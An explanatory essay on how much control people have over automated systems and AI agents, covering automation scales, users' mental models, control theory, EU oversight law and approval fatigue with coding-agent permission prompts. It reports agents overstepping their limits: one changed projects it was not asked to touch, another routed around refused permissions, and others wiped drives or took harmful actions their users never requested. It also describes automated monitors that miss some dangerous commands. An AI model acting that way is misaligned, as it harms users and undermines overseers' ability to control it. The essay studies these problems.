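# How much control people should have over AI and automated systems

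## What control over an automated system consists of

An automated system does part of a task that a person would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height, a thermostat runs the heating, and an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself) runs commands on a computer or sends messages. The designers of such a system have to decide how much of its behaviour the user can steer. Complete control requires knowledge and attention that few users have, but users with too little control can end up working against a system that is pursuing a different result from the one they want. Engineers were already classifying the levels of control in between in the 1970s, for undersea robots, and classifications derived from theirs now appear in car standards and in proposals for AI agents.

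### Setting goals and getting them

Soldiers use "control" to mean a commander's authority over subordinates, while control engineers use it to mean adjusting a machine's input to get the desired output. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, to cover a schoolteacher as well as a nuclear power plant, as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain, and then to reach them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control the draw either, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

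The definition concerns results more than commands. Its example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so still goes hungry. Similarly, a machine may carry out every command without giving the user the result they wanted. A user may also get that result every time without ever touching the machine's inner workings.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. Their example of an office that someone wants to keep within 2°C of 20°C illustrates all four. The person must be able to set that target and reset it later. Something must run a loop of sensing the temperature, deciding what to do, and acting. The heating must be powerful enough to compensate for changes in the weather, a condition that the cybernetician Ross Ashby named "requisite variety" in 1956. And the goals of the parts must agree with the goal of the whole, so that a timer installed to save energy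 doesn't turn off the heat at four in the afternoon. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide how reliable the result must be. Control is therefore a matter of degree, and two people can disagree about whether anyone is in control of a chilly office.

It helps designers to split what the user might control into four parts: the goal, the limits within which the system may pursue it, the individual steps, and when the system stops. A user with goal-level control sets the goal and the limits and leaves the rest to the system, while a user with step-level control decides or approves each action. The parts are easy to separate, and different people can control them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes pumps that let hospital patients give themselves painkillers by squeezing a trigger. The patient decides on each dose, but a lock blocks another one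 for six to ten minutes and caps the total over a few hours. A thermostat divides control the other way, since the resident picks the temperature but does not decide when the boiler fires.

The stop is cruder than the other three because it can prevent a bad result but cannot by itself produce a good one. For example, some cars can park themselves while the driver stands outside holding down a button on the key. If a dog runs in front of the car, the driver lets go and the car halts. A stop is one kind of override, which is any action by the user that cancels or replaces what the system is doing. Whether an override works depends on who has authority, meaning whose command takes effect when the user's and the system's commands conflict. The user does not always have authority. On some jet aircraft, the system will not apply reverse thrust, even if the pilot calls for it, until a gauge in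 the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

### Scales of automation

A level of automation states how much of a task the system does without the user. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Later writers usually give its ten levels in a condensed form:

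1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person if it decides to.
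10. It decides and does everything, ignoring the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a good deal in practice because a person's absence counts as refusal at level 5 but as agreement at level 6.

The list mixes together who chooses, who acts and who finds out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates some of these by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A collision warning in a car automates the first two by measuring the gap and working out the danger, but leaves the choice and the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking briefly automates all four.

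Carmakers use a shorter scale, which the engineering body SAE International defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 feature handles steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both, while the driver watches the road and steps in when needed. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person while it stays within its conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart for the general public, puts the main division between Levels 2 and 3, with the person still driving at Level 2 and below, even with their feet off the pedals.

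Each level describes a feature rather than a whole car, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 system for traffic jams. SAE International excludes the choice of destination and departure time from the driving task, so the levels don't reflect that a passenger who types an address into a Level 5 car has set its goal. The standard also counts only sustained driving. Emergency braking is momentary, so it doesn't affect the level, and a Level 0 car may still brake when its driver has not. The scale therefore measures who carries out the steps of driving, and barely covers goals or authority.

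Designers can't determine from these scales which level works best. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested several levels in a simulated control task, partly in the hope that intermediate levels would keep operators involved. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models describe what operators of complex real systems do.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

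*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds its scale around the user instead of the machine. It defines an agent's autonomy as how far the agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and argues that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capabilities. To illustrate this, the paper describes an agent at different levels of autonomy and keeps everything else the same. The agent always shares the user's computer and has the same model, which can operate a computer through its screen, and the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

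As *operator*, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code once the user starts working on the data. Apart from making suggestions, it acts only when the user calls on it or accepts one.

A *collaborator* gets a draft plan from the agent and edits it. In the example, the user leaves the agent to read and summarise reports but develops the hypotheses and analyses the data themselves, and they work side by side in a shared document. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides that it can skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any moment, for example if it starts repeating the same search or inventing references.

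When the user becomes a *consultant*, the agent plans and carries out the whole job and asks the user for opinions, such as which literature deserves a closer look or whether the references seem reliable. If the user objects to collecting figures before anyone has seen the research questions, the agent will drop that step from its plan. The user can pause the agent, comment on its document and ask it to redo things, but may no longer be able to edit the text directly.

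The agent contacts an *approver* only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval. The user can specify these actions before the work starts, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent shows its plan without asking for comments, chooses its own datasets, and asks the user for an access key when an analysis tool requires one. If the user doesn't have a key, the agent changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm a casual style with bullet points, whereas the consultant's agent would have asked what the user wanted from a report.

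The *observer* makes the request and receives a finished report, with figures. While the system works, the observer can read an activity log or use an emergency off-switch. By Chin and colleagues' definition, this user has rather little control, however good the report is, because they set a goal once and cannot reset it.

Feng and colleagues offer the five versions as sketches of what a developer could build, without recommending any. The sketches support the argument that a very capable agent can have little autonomy, since developers can plainly make it wait for permission before every action. They are less convincing on whether an agent with few abilities can have a lot of autonomy. Such an agent can run unsupervised if its job is narrow enough, such as feeding sums to a calculator all day. But for a job like the research report, an agent that consults its user has to judge when a question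 is worth asking, and one that seeks approval has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list both as unsolved problems. Their proposed test of autonomy also starts the agent off alone and adds help from a user until the agent passes some threshold of success, which looks a lot like a measurement of capability. A fair reading is that capability limits how much autonomy is sensible for a given job, and that developers are free to choose any level below that limit.

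### Whether more automation means less control

Every scale so far runs along one line, from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything, so more automation has to mean less human control. Shneiderman thinks this picture has misled designers for decades, including himself, as he printed it in his own textbook. He proposes two separate axes, one for human control and one for automation, and says designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

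His evidence is familiar devices that combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. A phone camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaky hands, while the user previews the picture, chooses when to take it and can touch the screen to move the focus from a bush to a face. A lift automatically coordinates with neighbouring lifts and opens its doors only at a floor, while the passenger chooses the floor. This combination doesn't suit everything. An airbag has to fire before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. He also warns of danger at both extremes. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, while too much human control allows mistakes that interlocks exist to prevent, such as opening a self-cleaning oven at 600°F.

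There is still a decent case for the single line. SAE International's levels are based on a principle that is hard to dispute, which is that if the system steers, the driver does not. Systems in which both steer at once complicate this, but as a rule the user no longer decides the steps that the machine takes over. The user can also lose control beyond those steps, because people who stop doing a task tend to stop watching it closely and get out of practice, which makes an override harder to use well. Shneiderman himself lists declining skills and attention among the problems his framework leaves unresolved.

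Much of the disagreement is about which part of control each side means. More automation usually does leave people with less control over the steps, but it often gives them more control over the goal. No resident could hold a bedroom at 18°C all night by hand, but anyone can with a thermostat. If control means setting and achieving goals, Shneiderman is right about the thermostat, the camera and the lift.

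With all of these devices, the user can state the goal completely with a dial or a button and see at once whether the machine has met it. The request about the economic impact of generative AI, by contrast, leaves open which sources count, which effects matter and what sort of report would help, and the agent settles those questions as it works. A user who delegates the steps therefore also delegates some of the goal, and a control panel with better feedback would only partly restore the user's control over it. Shneiderman more or less conceded this in 2020, when he wrote that complex and poorly understood tasks need both high control and high automation and were still at the research frontier. He classed that year's self-driving cars as highly automated with inadequate human control.

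Control also matters to people other than the user because it affects who should answer for the result. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons with a 2013 report. The phrase has since spread to AI in general but still has no agreed definition, according to Liu and Xu in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control* (2021), interpret it as requiring that the system respond to the moral reasons of the people concerned and that at least one person who designs or uses it properly understand what it may do. They also require that nobody have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver who may take the wheel at any time but has lost track of the road has more authority than ability, as does a manager who has the final say over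 hiring but signs whatever the software recommends.

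## What users must know to control an AI system

A manager who has the final say over hiring needs to be able to tell when the software's recommendation is a bad one. More generally, anyone who operates a system has to predict what it will do in response to a command. They base their predictions on a mental model, their own idea of how the system works. This model can be crude, and they may be unable to put it into words. But if it leads them to predict the wrong thing, they will give the wrong command, even if the controls are well designed or as simple as a single dial on a wall.

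### Two theories of the thermostat

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and found that they had two theories of how a thermostat works. According to the feedback theory, it measures the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the house at the setting. According to the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, so a higher setting makes heat flow faster. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator. When he felt cold, he might turn it up high for a while and then turn it down.

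Setting the thermostat higher doesn't heat a house faster if the furnace runs at only one speed. Suppose a house is at 15°C, the resident wants 20°C, and the furnace warms the house by 5°C an hour. If the resident sets the dial to 20°C, the furnace runs for an hour and stops. If the resident sets it to 28°C, the house still takes an hour to reach 20°C, but the furnace then keeps running. Unless someone turns it down, it will burn fuel for at least another hour and a half and make the house far too hot.

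The valve theory is right about some heaters. A heat pump may switch on an extra electric heater when the room is more than about 1°C below the setting, so turning up the thermostat can heat the house faster, at a higher cost.

Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. His evidence was thin. Of the 12 people he interviewed in detail, two described the full theory and at least three described part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, 24% to 46% would set the dial above the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions they had answered first.

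Kempton also looked at hourly records from two houses in New Jersey. One household changed the setting when people got up, went out or had a meal. The other changed it at least once an hour whenever someone was awake, which makes sense for people who think they must balance heat coming in against heat escaping. But Kempton could not interview either household, and he admitted that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record. Other people barely touch the controls. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and put about a quarter of households in that group.

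People still believe the valve theory partly because it often gives good results. Someone who comes in from the cold still feels cold when the air reaches 20°C, because their clothes and the walls haven't warmed up, so they may be more comfortable if the house overheats for a while. The theory also correctly predicts that lower settings save fuel. One woman's husband believed the more accurate feedback theory, and concluded from it that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to reheat the whole house in the morning. He overlooked that a cooler house loses less heat. Kempton thought that a theory good for designing thermostats is not necessarily good for using them.

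### Having enough responses and choosing between them

In control theory, having enough possible responses is separate from knowing which one to pick, and a user needs both. The law of requisite variety, which Ashby (1956) set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, concerns the number of responses.

Suppose a room loses 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees overnight, depending on the weather, and someone has to set the heater before going to bed. If the heater has only two settings, which add 0 or 3 degrees, the best policy is to use the lower one when the loss will be 0, 1 or 2 and the higher one when it will be 3, 4 or 5. The room will still end up 0, 1 or 2 degrees too cold. No policy can leave fewer than three possible outcomes, because there are six possible losses and only two settings. A heater with six settings, from 0 to 5 degrees, could keep the room at the same temperature every morning.

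The general rule, as *Ashby Ch 11*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, explains it, is that *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. This assumes that two different disturbances never lead to the same outcome when the response is the same. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Here V stands for variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities. *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts another term for buffering, which reduces the effect of disturbances before anyone responds to them, as insulation does for a house.

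The six-setting heater is better only for someone who knows how cold the night will be and which setting makes up for it. A person choosing at random has a one-in-two chance of picking the better of two settings, but only a one-in-six chance of picking the best of six. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* states as a separate principle that a controller needs more knowledge to choose among more actions. Adding controls therefore improves the best result a user can get, but makes it harder for an uninformed user to get it.

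### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that knowledge of this kind is compulsory. In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). They count regulation as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. To measure this, they use entropy:

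H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always responds the same way to the same state. In symbols, the response R is a function of the state S, or R = h(S).

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in different ways. If the responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by always choosing the one that leads to the more common outcome, so it is not optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, it could drop one of them and lose nothing, so it is not as simple as it could be.

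*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through an example with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator always produces the same outcome. In the third, it tosses a coin to choose between that outcome and a second one. The first outcome has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator produced the first outcome in all three states, the entropy would be zero.

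Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses follow from the system's states. This is much weaker than what most people mean by a model. As the LessWrong post points out, h can be a constant function, in which case the regulator does the same thing whatever happens. The definition of success is also odd, since it would count a thermostat that reliably keeps a living room at 350°F as successful. The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others can do equally well without being models.

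The theorem assumes that the regulator responds to the state of the system. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that an ordinary thermostat measures only the outcome, the room's temperature, but Conant and Ashby thought the theorem covered this case too. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) considers the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real-world settings, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that its definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose.

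Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) offer a repaired version of the theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that if a system can keep itself or its surroundings within a desired range, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment, with the system updating those beliefs as signals arrive. But they allow these beliefs to be trivial, and the interpretation depends on the observer as much as on the system. So neither theorem shows that a person needs an accurate picture of a machine to control it.

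The 1970 paper's distinction between correcting errors after they occur and preventing them is more useful for thinking about users. A cow generates heat by reflex after its blood cools, but it can also sense cold air on its skin and react before its blood cools. Users can also work in both ways. Someone who sees the result of each command at once, and can undo it, can manage with a poor mental model. If the results come late, are out of sight or can't be undone, the user has to predict them.

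### Understanding before control

In *You should not control what you do not understand*, Barbosa and Barbosa (2019) argue that giving people control over AI is dangerous unless they understand how it behaves. People usually learn software by trying things out, which is safe if they can reverse their mistakes. Barbosa and Barbosa think this works badly for AI, because its behaviour is hard to predict and depends on training data the user has never seen. A user may have to try an enormous number of inputs to learn how a system works, and can still meet a new case that it handles differently. Mistakes may also be much more serious than in ordinary software. Barbosa and Barbosa therefore want designers to explain a system before giving users control over it, and they warn companies against adding controls merely to please customers.

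Roy and colleagues are credited with distinguishing control over outcomes from control over the model itself. Moving one email out of the junk folder changes an outcome, while retraining the filter changes how it will treat all future email. Control over the model requires more understanding because the user can't see most of the consequences when making the change. Products often combine the two. Clicking "junk" may remove a message and also train the filter, even if the user only wanted to remove the message.

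This short position paper has no experiment and is more convincing about control over models than about control over outcomes. Refusing people control leaves the system's own errors uncorrected. An applicant who has no idea how a credit-scoring system works may still know that it has their income wrong.

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether explanations help people correct an AI system. They built an internet radio service that started a station from the name of one artist. Users could then rate songs, tell the service that a song was too mellow, or set general rules, such as never playing anything from the 1980s. Only one of the 62 participants was familiar with computer science. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson intended to give them a *functional* mental model, meaning knowledge of how to operate the service. Thirty of them spent another 15 minutes on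 how it chose songs, to give them a *structural* model, meaning knowledge of how and why it works. They learned, for example, how it decided that two artists were similar. This should have helped them see that a specific word like "Merseybeat" would steer a station better than a broad one like "oldies".

The extra lesson improved their understanding. People who had taken the lesson scored higher than the others on a test of which action would fix a given problem, both straight afterwards and at the end of the five-day study. The others did not significantly improve by using the service, but they thought they had. Their average confidence that they understood the service rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost as high as that of the people who had taken the lesson.

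However, the people who took the extra lesson were not significantly more satisfied with their playlists, and test scores at the end of the study did not predict satisfaction. People whose scores improved most during the study were more likely to say that their corrections had been worth the effort, but this explained only about 7% of the variation in their answers. Kulesza and colleagues think that the improved understanding made the corrections more effective. It could also be that people whose corrections happened to work learned more from them. The service had songs by only about 5,300 artists, so some listeners could not have got the music they wanted however well they understood the system.

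### What developers understand about their agents

Software developers ought to be in a better position than radio listeners, since many of them work with AI agents every day and can read the code the agents write. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who work in software and then surveyed another 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 24.3% said partly and 0.9% said not at all. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the survey offered fixed answers while the interviews were open-ended, but talking about a tool for half an hour may well reveal gaps in understanding that a fixed-answer question misses.

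Although 73.0% of the 115 respondents claimed full understanding, 62.6% doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed to do, so at least 41 people must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible if these people meant that they understood the finished work. One interviewee reported understanding the output and whatever else was observable, but not what happened "under the hood". Most respondents built their understanding afterwards: 73.9% checked the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% read its logs or its account of its reasoning.

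Checking afterwards works well for code that a developer can test and discard. It is less helpful when the agent acts on something the developer did not expect it to touch. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too. Another approved an action expecting one result and got a different one.

### Driving without knowing the engine

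Most drivers control their cars well but could not explain how an engine works. This is a good objection to the idea that users must understand a system's mechanism before they can control it. Drivers need to know what will happen when they turn the wheel or press the brake. The wheel does much the same thing every time, the driver sees the result at once, and most mistakes are small enough to correct before they matter. Knowing the mechanism is useful mainly when something goes wrong, such as when the car won't start. Kempton's evidence also supports this objection, since people with a false theory of how a thermostat works often kept themselves comfortable.

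Users should be able to predict how a system will respond to their commands in the situations that matter. Knowing the algorithm is useful only if it improves those predictions. This requirement is much easier to meet than one that users understand the algorithm, but many AI systems still don't meet it.

AI systems are hard to control partly because their interfaces don't make it easy to tell how they will settle the choices that a request leaves open. Lam, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Objectives*, say that chat interfaces reveal too little for people to form reliable mental models. Their software watches what is on the user's screen, infers what the user is trying to do, and shows this goal as text that the user can edit. In a test, 205 participants rated the accuracy of the inferred goals at an average of 1.92 on a scale from −3 to +3. Editing the goal lets users correct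 a misunderstanding about it, but doesn't tell them what steps the system will take to reach it.

The behaviour of an AI system can also change after the user has learned it. A recommender adjusts to each new rating, and a company may replace the model behind a chatbot. Cars rarely change in this way, though some thermostats now come close because energy companies can change their settings remotely.

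Agents add another difficulty because they choose their own steps. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who, while fixing a program, had refused several of an agent's requests for permission. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the developer could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Agents normally respond to a refusal by looking for another way to finish the task, so a user who means to rule out a whole approach may rule out only one action. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say which they mean.

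Feedback often comes too late to make up for these wrong predictions. Agents may run in the background, sometimes through several other agents at once. Approval prompts that show commands instead of effects leave the user to work out what the commands will do.

Lessons on how language models work would probably not help much. Another interviewee knew the basic principles of machine learning and still could not say what the coding tool was doing. Firm limits may help more, because they let users reliably predict some of what an agent will do without knowing how it reasons. For instance, if an agent can write to only one folder, the user knows it won't change files anywhere else. Developers seem to agree. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 81.3% were more willing to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded.

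### What EU law requires overseers to understand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a legal standard for how well overseers must understand "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable overseers to understand the systems' relevant capacities and limitations. Overseers should know enough to monitor the system and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

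Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stop the system safely and to disregard or reverse its output. It does not require them to know the algorithm. How much they must understand depends on what is "appropriate and proportionate", so a recruiter and a bank's risk analyst might need different explanations. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

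These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments the EU adopted that year, known as the digital omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts and toys.

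## Why people cannot check every action

An overseer who understands a system well and has the authority to stop it may not be looking when it does something wrong. Step-level control works only if someone checks every step. Most coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, offer this kind of control through permission prompts. Before running a command or changing a file, the agent shows the developer the proposed action, and the developer approves or refuses it. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

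A single session can involve hundreds of these prompts. A developer who spent half a minute on each of 200 prompts would spend an hour and forty minutes on them. One developer told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that this defeated the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People who have to approve one action after another tend to look at each one less closely, a decline known as approval fatigue.

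### Knowing the risks and approving anyway

People do not seem to approve dangerous actions mainly out of ignorance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found little sign that those who knew most about the risks read approval prompts most closely. The developers reported how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including reading passwords and running destructive commands. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be chance.

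Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% versus 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone also reported approving without close review more often, for six of the seven types. Knowing about the dangers did not make these developers read every prompt. It may not have made them careless either, since careless people may run into more incidents.

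In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

People can also put effort into checking and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, and recorded where they looked and what they clicked. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed, and sometimes it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly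 confident, in some cases because they had run only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. A dangerous command waiting for approval resembles a silent defect, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### An experiment with one dangerous command

Surveys depend on what people notice and admit about their own habits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured what people did. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had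 changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic compared them with "auto mode", in which an AI model, instead of the user, checks proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so adding their judgement to the automated check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943 and left 110 unblocked.

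The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, stopping about 17% of those that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Not recognizing the danger might explain why a tester approved the command, but it can't easily explain the decline, since people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like during one session. Part of the decline could be because testers who click without reading get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented late in the sessions. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command would appear.

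Psychologists have long known of similar declines. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of habituation in code reviewers, cites Mackworth's demonstration that people become worse at monitoring the longer they do it. To a developer, prompts about harmless commands are much like false alarms, and the study also cites the "cry-wolf effect", in which people respond less to alarms after repeated false ones.

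There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap between the testers and the automated check. Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers whose own files are at risk. It is also unclear how much the testers knew, because Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers" but its chart caption, quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), calls them "paid developers". Willison, an independent developer, accepts that constantly asking people to click "OK" won't keep them safe, but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands.

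The check also does less well on subtler cases. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Often it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic concedes in the article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. After the experiment, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

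Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had their own work at stake, but they chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment.

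### Whether a high approval rate is a bad sign

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many users approve single actions by reflex.

One objection is that most of the actions are safe, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Figures for Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, support this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex ran 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach. The other 720 would have interrupted the user with a request for approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. If all its decisions were right, a perfect human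 reviewer would have approved 99% of the 720, more than the 97% for Claude Code.

The approval rate alone is almost no evidence of whether people are paying attention. If one action in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 and someone who never reads the prompts approves all 100. The rejection rate for plans isn't conclusive either, because plans give users more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because they prefer another approach. But it does show that users are willing to refuse an agent when they have an opinion about its proposal, which is one reason to ask them about plans instead of single steps.

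The experiment with the dangerous command is much better evidence, because the researchers knew the right answer. The testers should have rejected all 1,053 commands, but they approved 86% of them. The fact that most real actions are safe can't explain this result.

It may, however, help explain why people miss the dangerous ones. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, a developer would have to read about 100 prompts to find one worth refusing, which would take about 50 minutes at half a minute each. That time is well spent if the refused action would have deleted a company's customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file. The developer can't know which before reading the prompts.

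People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and have studied it mostly by asking people to search for objects in pictures. When the object appears in 10% of the pictures or fewer, untrained people may miss it 40% of the time or more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too. Targets may be much rarer outside the laboratory. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that they appear well below 1% of the time in cancer screening and baggage checks.

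In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared how 60 people searched for rare and common targets. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Telling people to slow down may not help much. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs, and only one improved detection of rare targets. That remedy mixed in short bursts of trials in which targets were common and gave people feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms.

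Reading commands is different from searching pictures, so these miss rates don't directly apply to it. But the effect could explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even before they had seen many prompts.

### Prompts that users switch off or cannot interpret

Users who are tired of permission prompts can often turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with the word "python". Since Python is a general-purpose programming language, this rule permits almost anything.

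Experience seems to encourage people to let agents act without approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experienced users also interrupt agents more often. Some of them may therefore have stopped approving actions in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong. That may suit them better, but they can't stop a harmful command that runs before they notice it.

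*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, first posted in April 2026) analysed 290 public reports about agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an agent wiping a drive, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had approval switched off, and in 31, the prompts did not show what effect the action would have. At least six reports involved both problems.

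A prompt may be too short to be informative. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. The command "cargo build" ordinarily assembles a program, but if one of the program's outside components is malicious, it could also read the developer's private login key and change their system settings. Even an expert would have to inspect all the code the command runs to know what they were approving.

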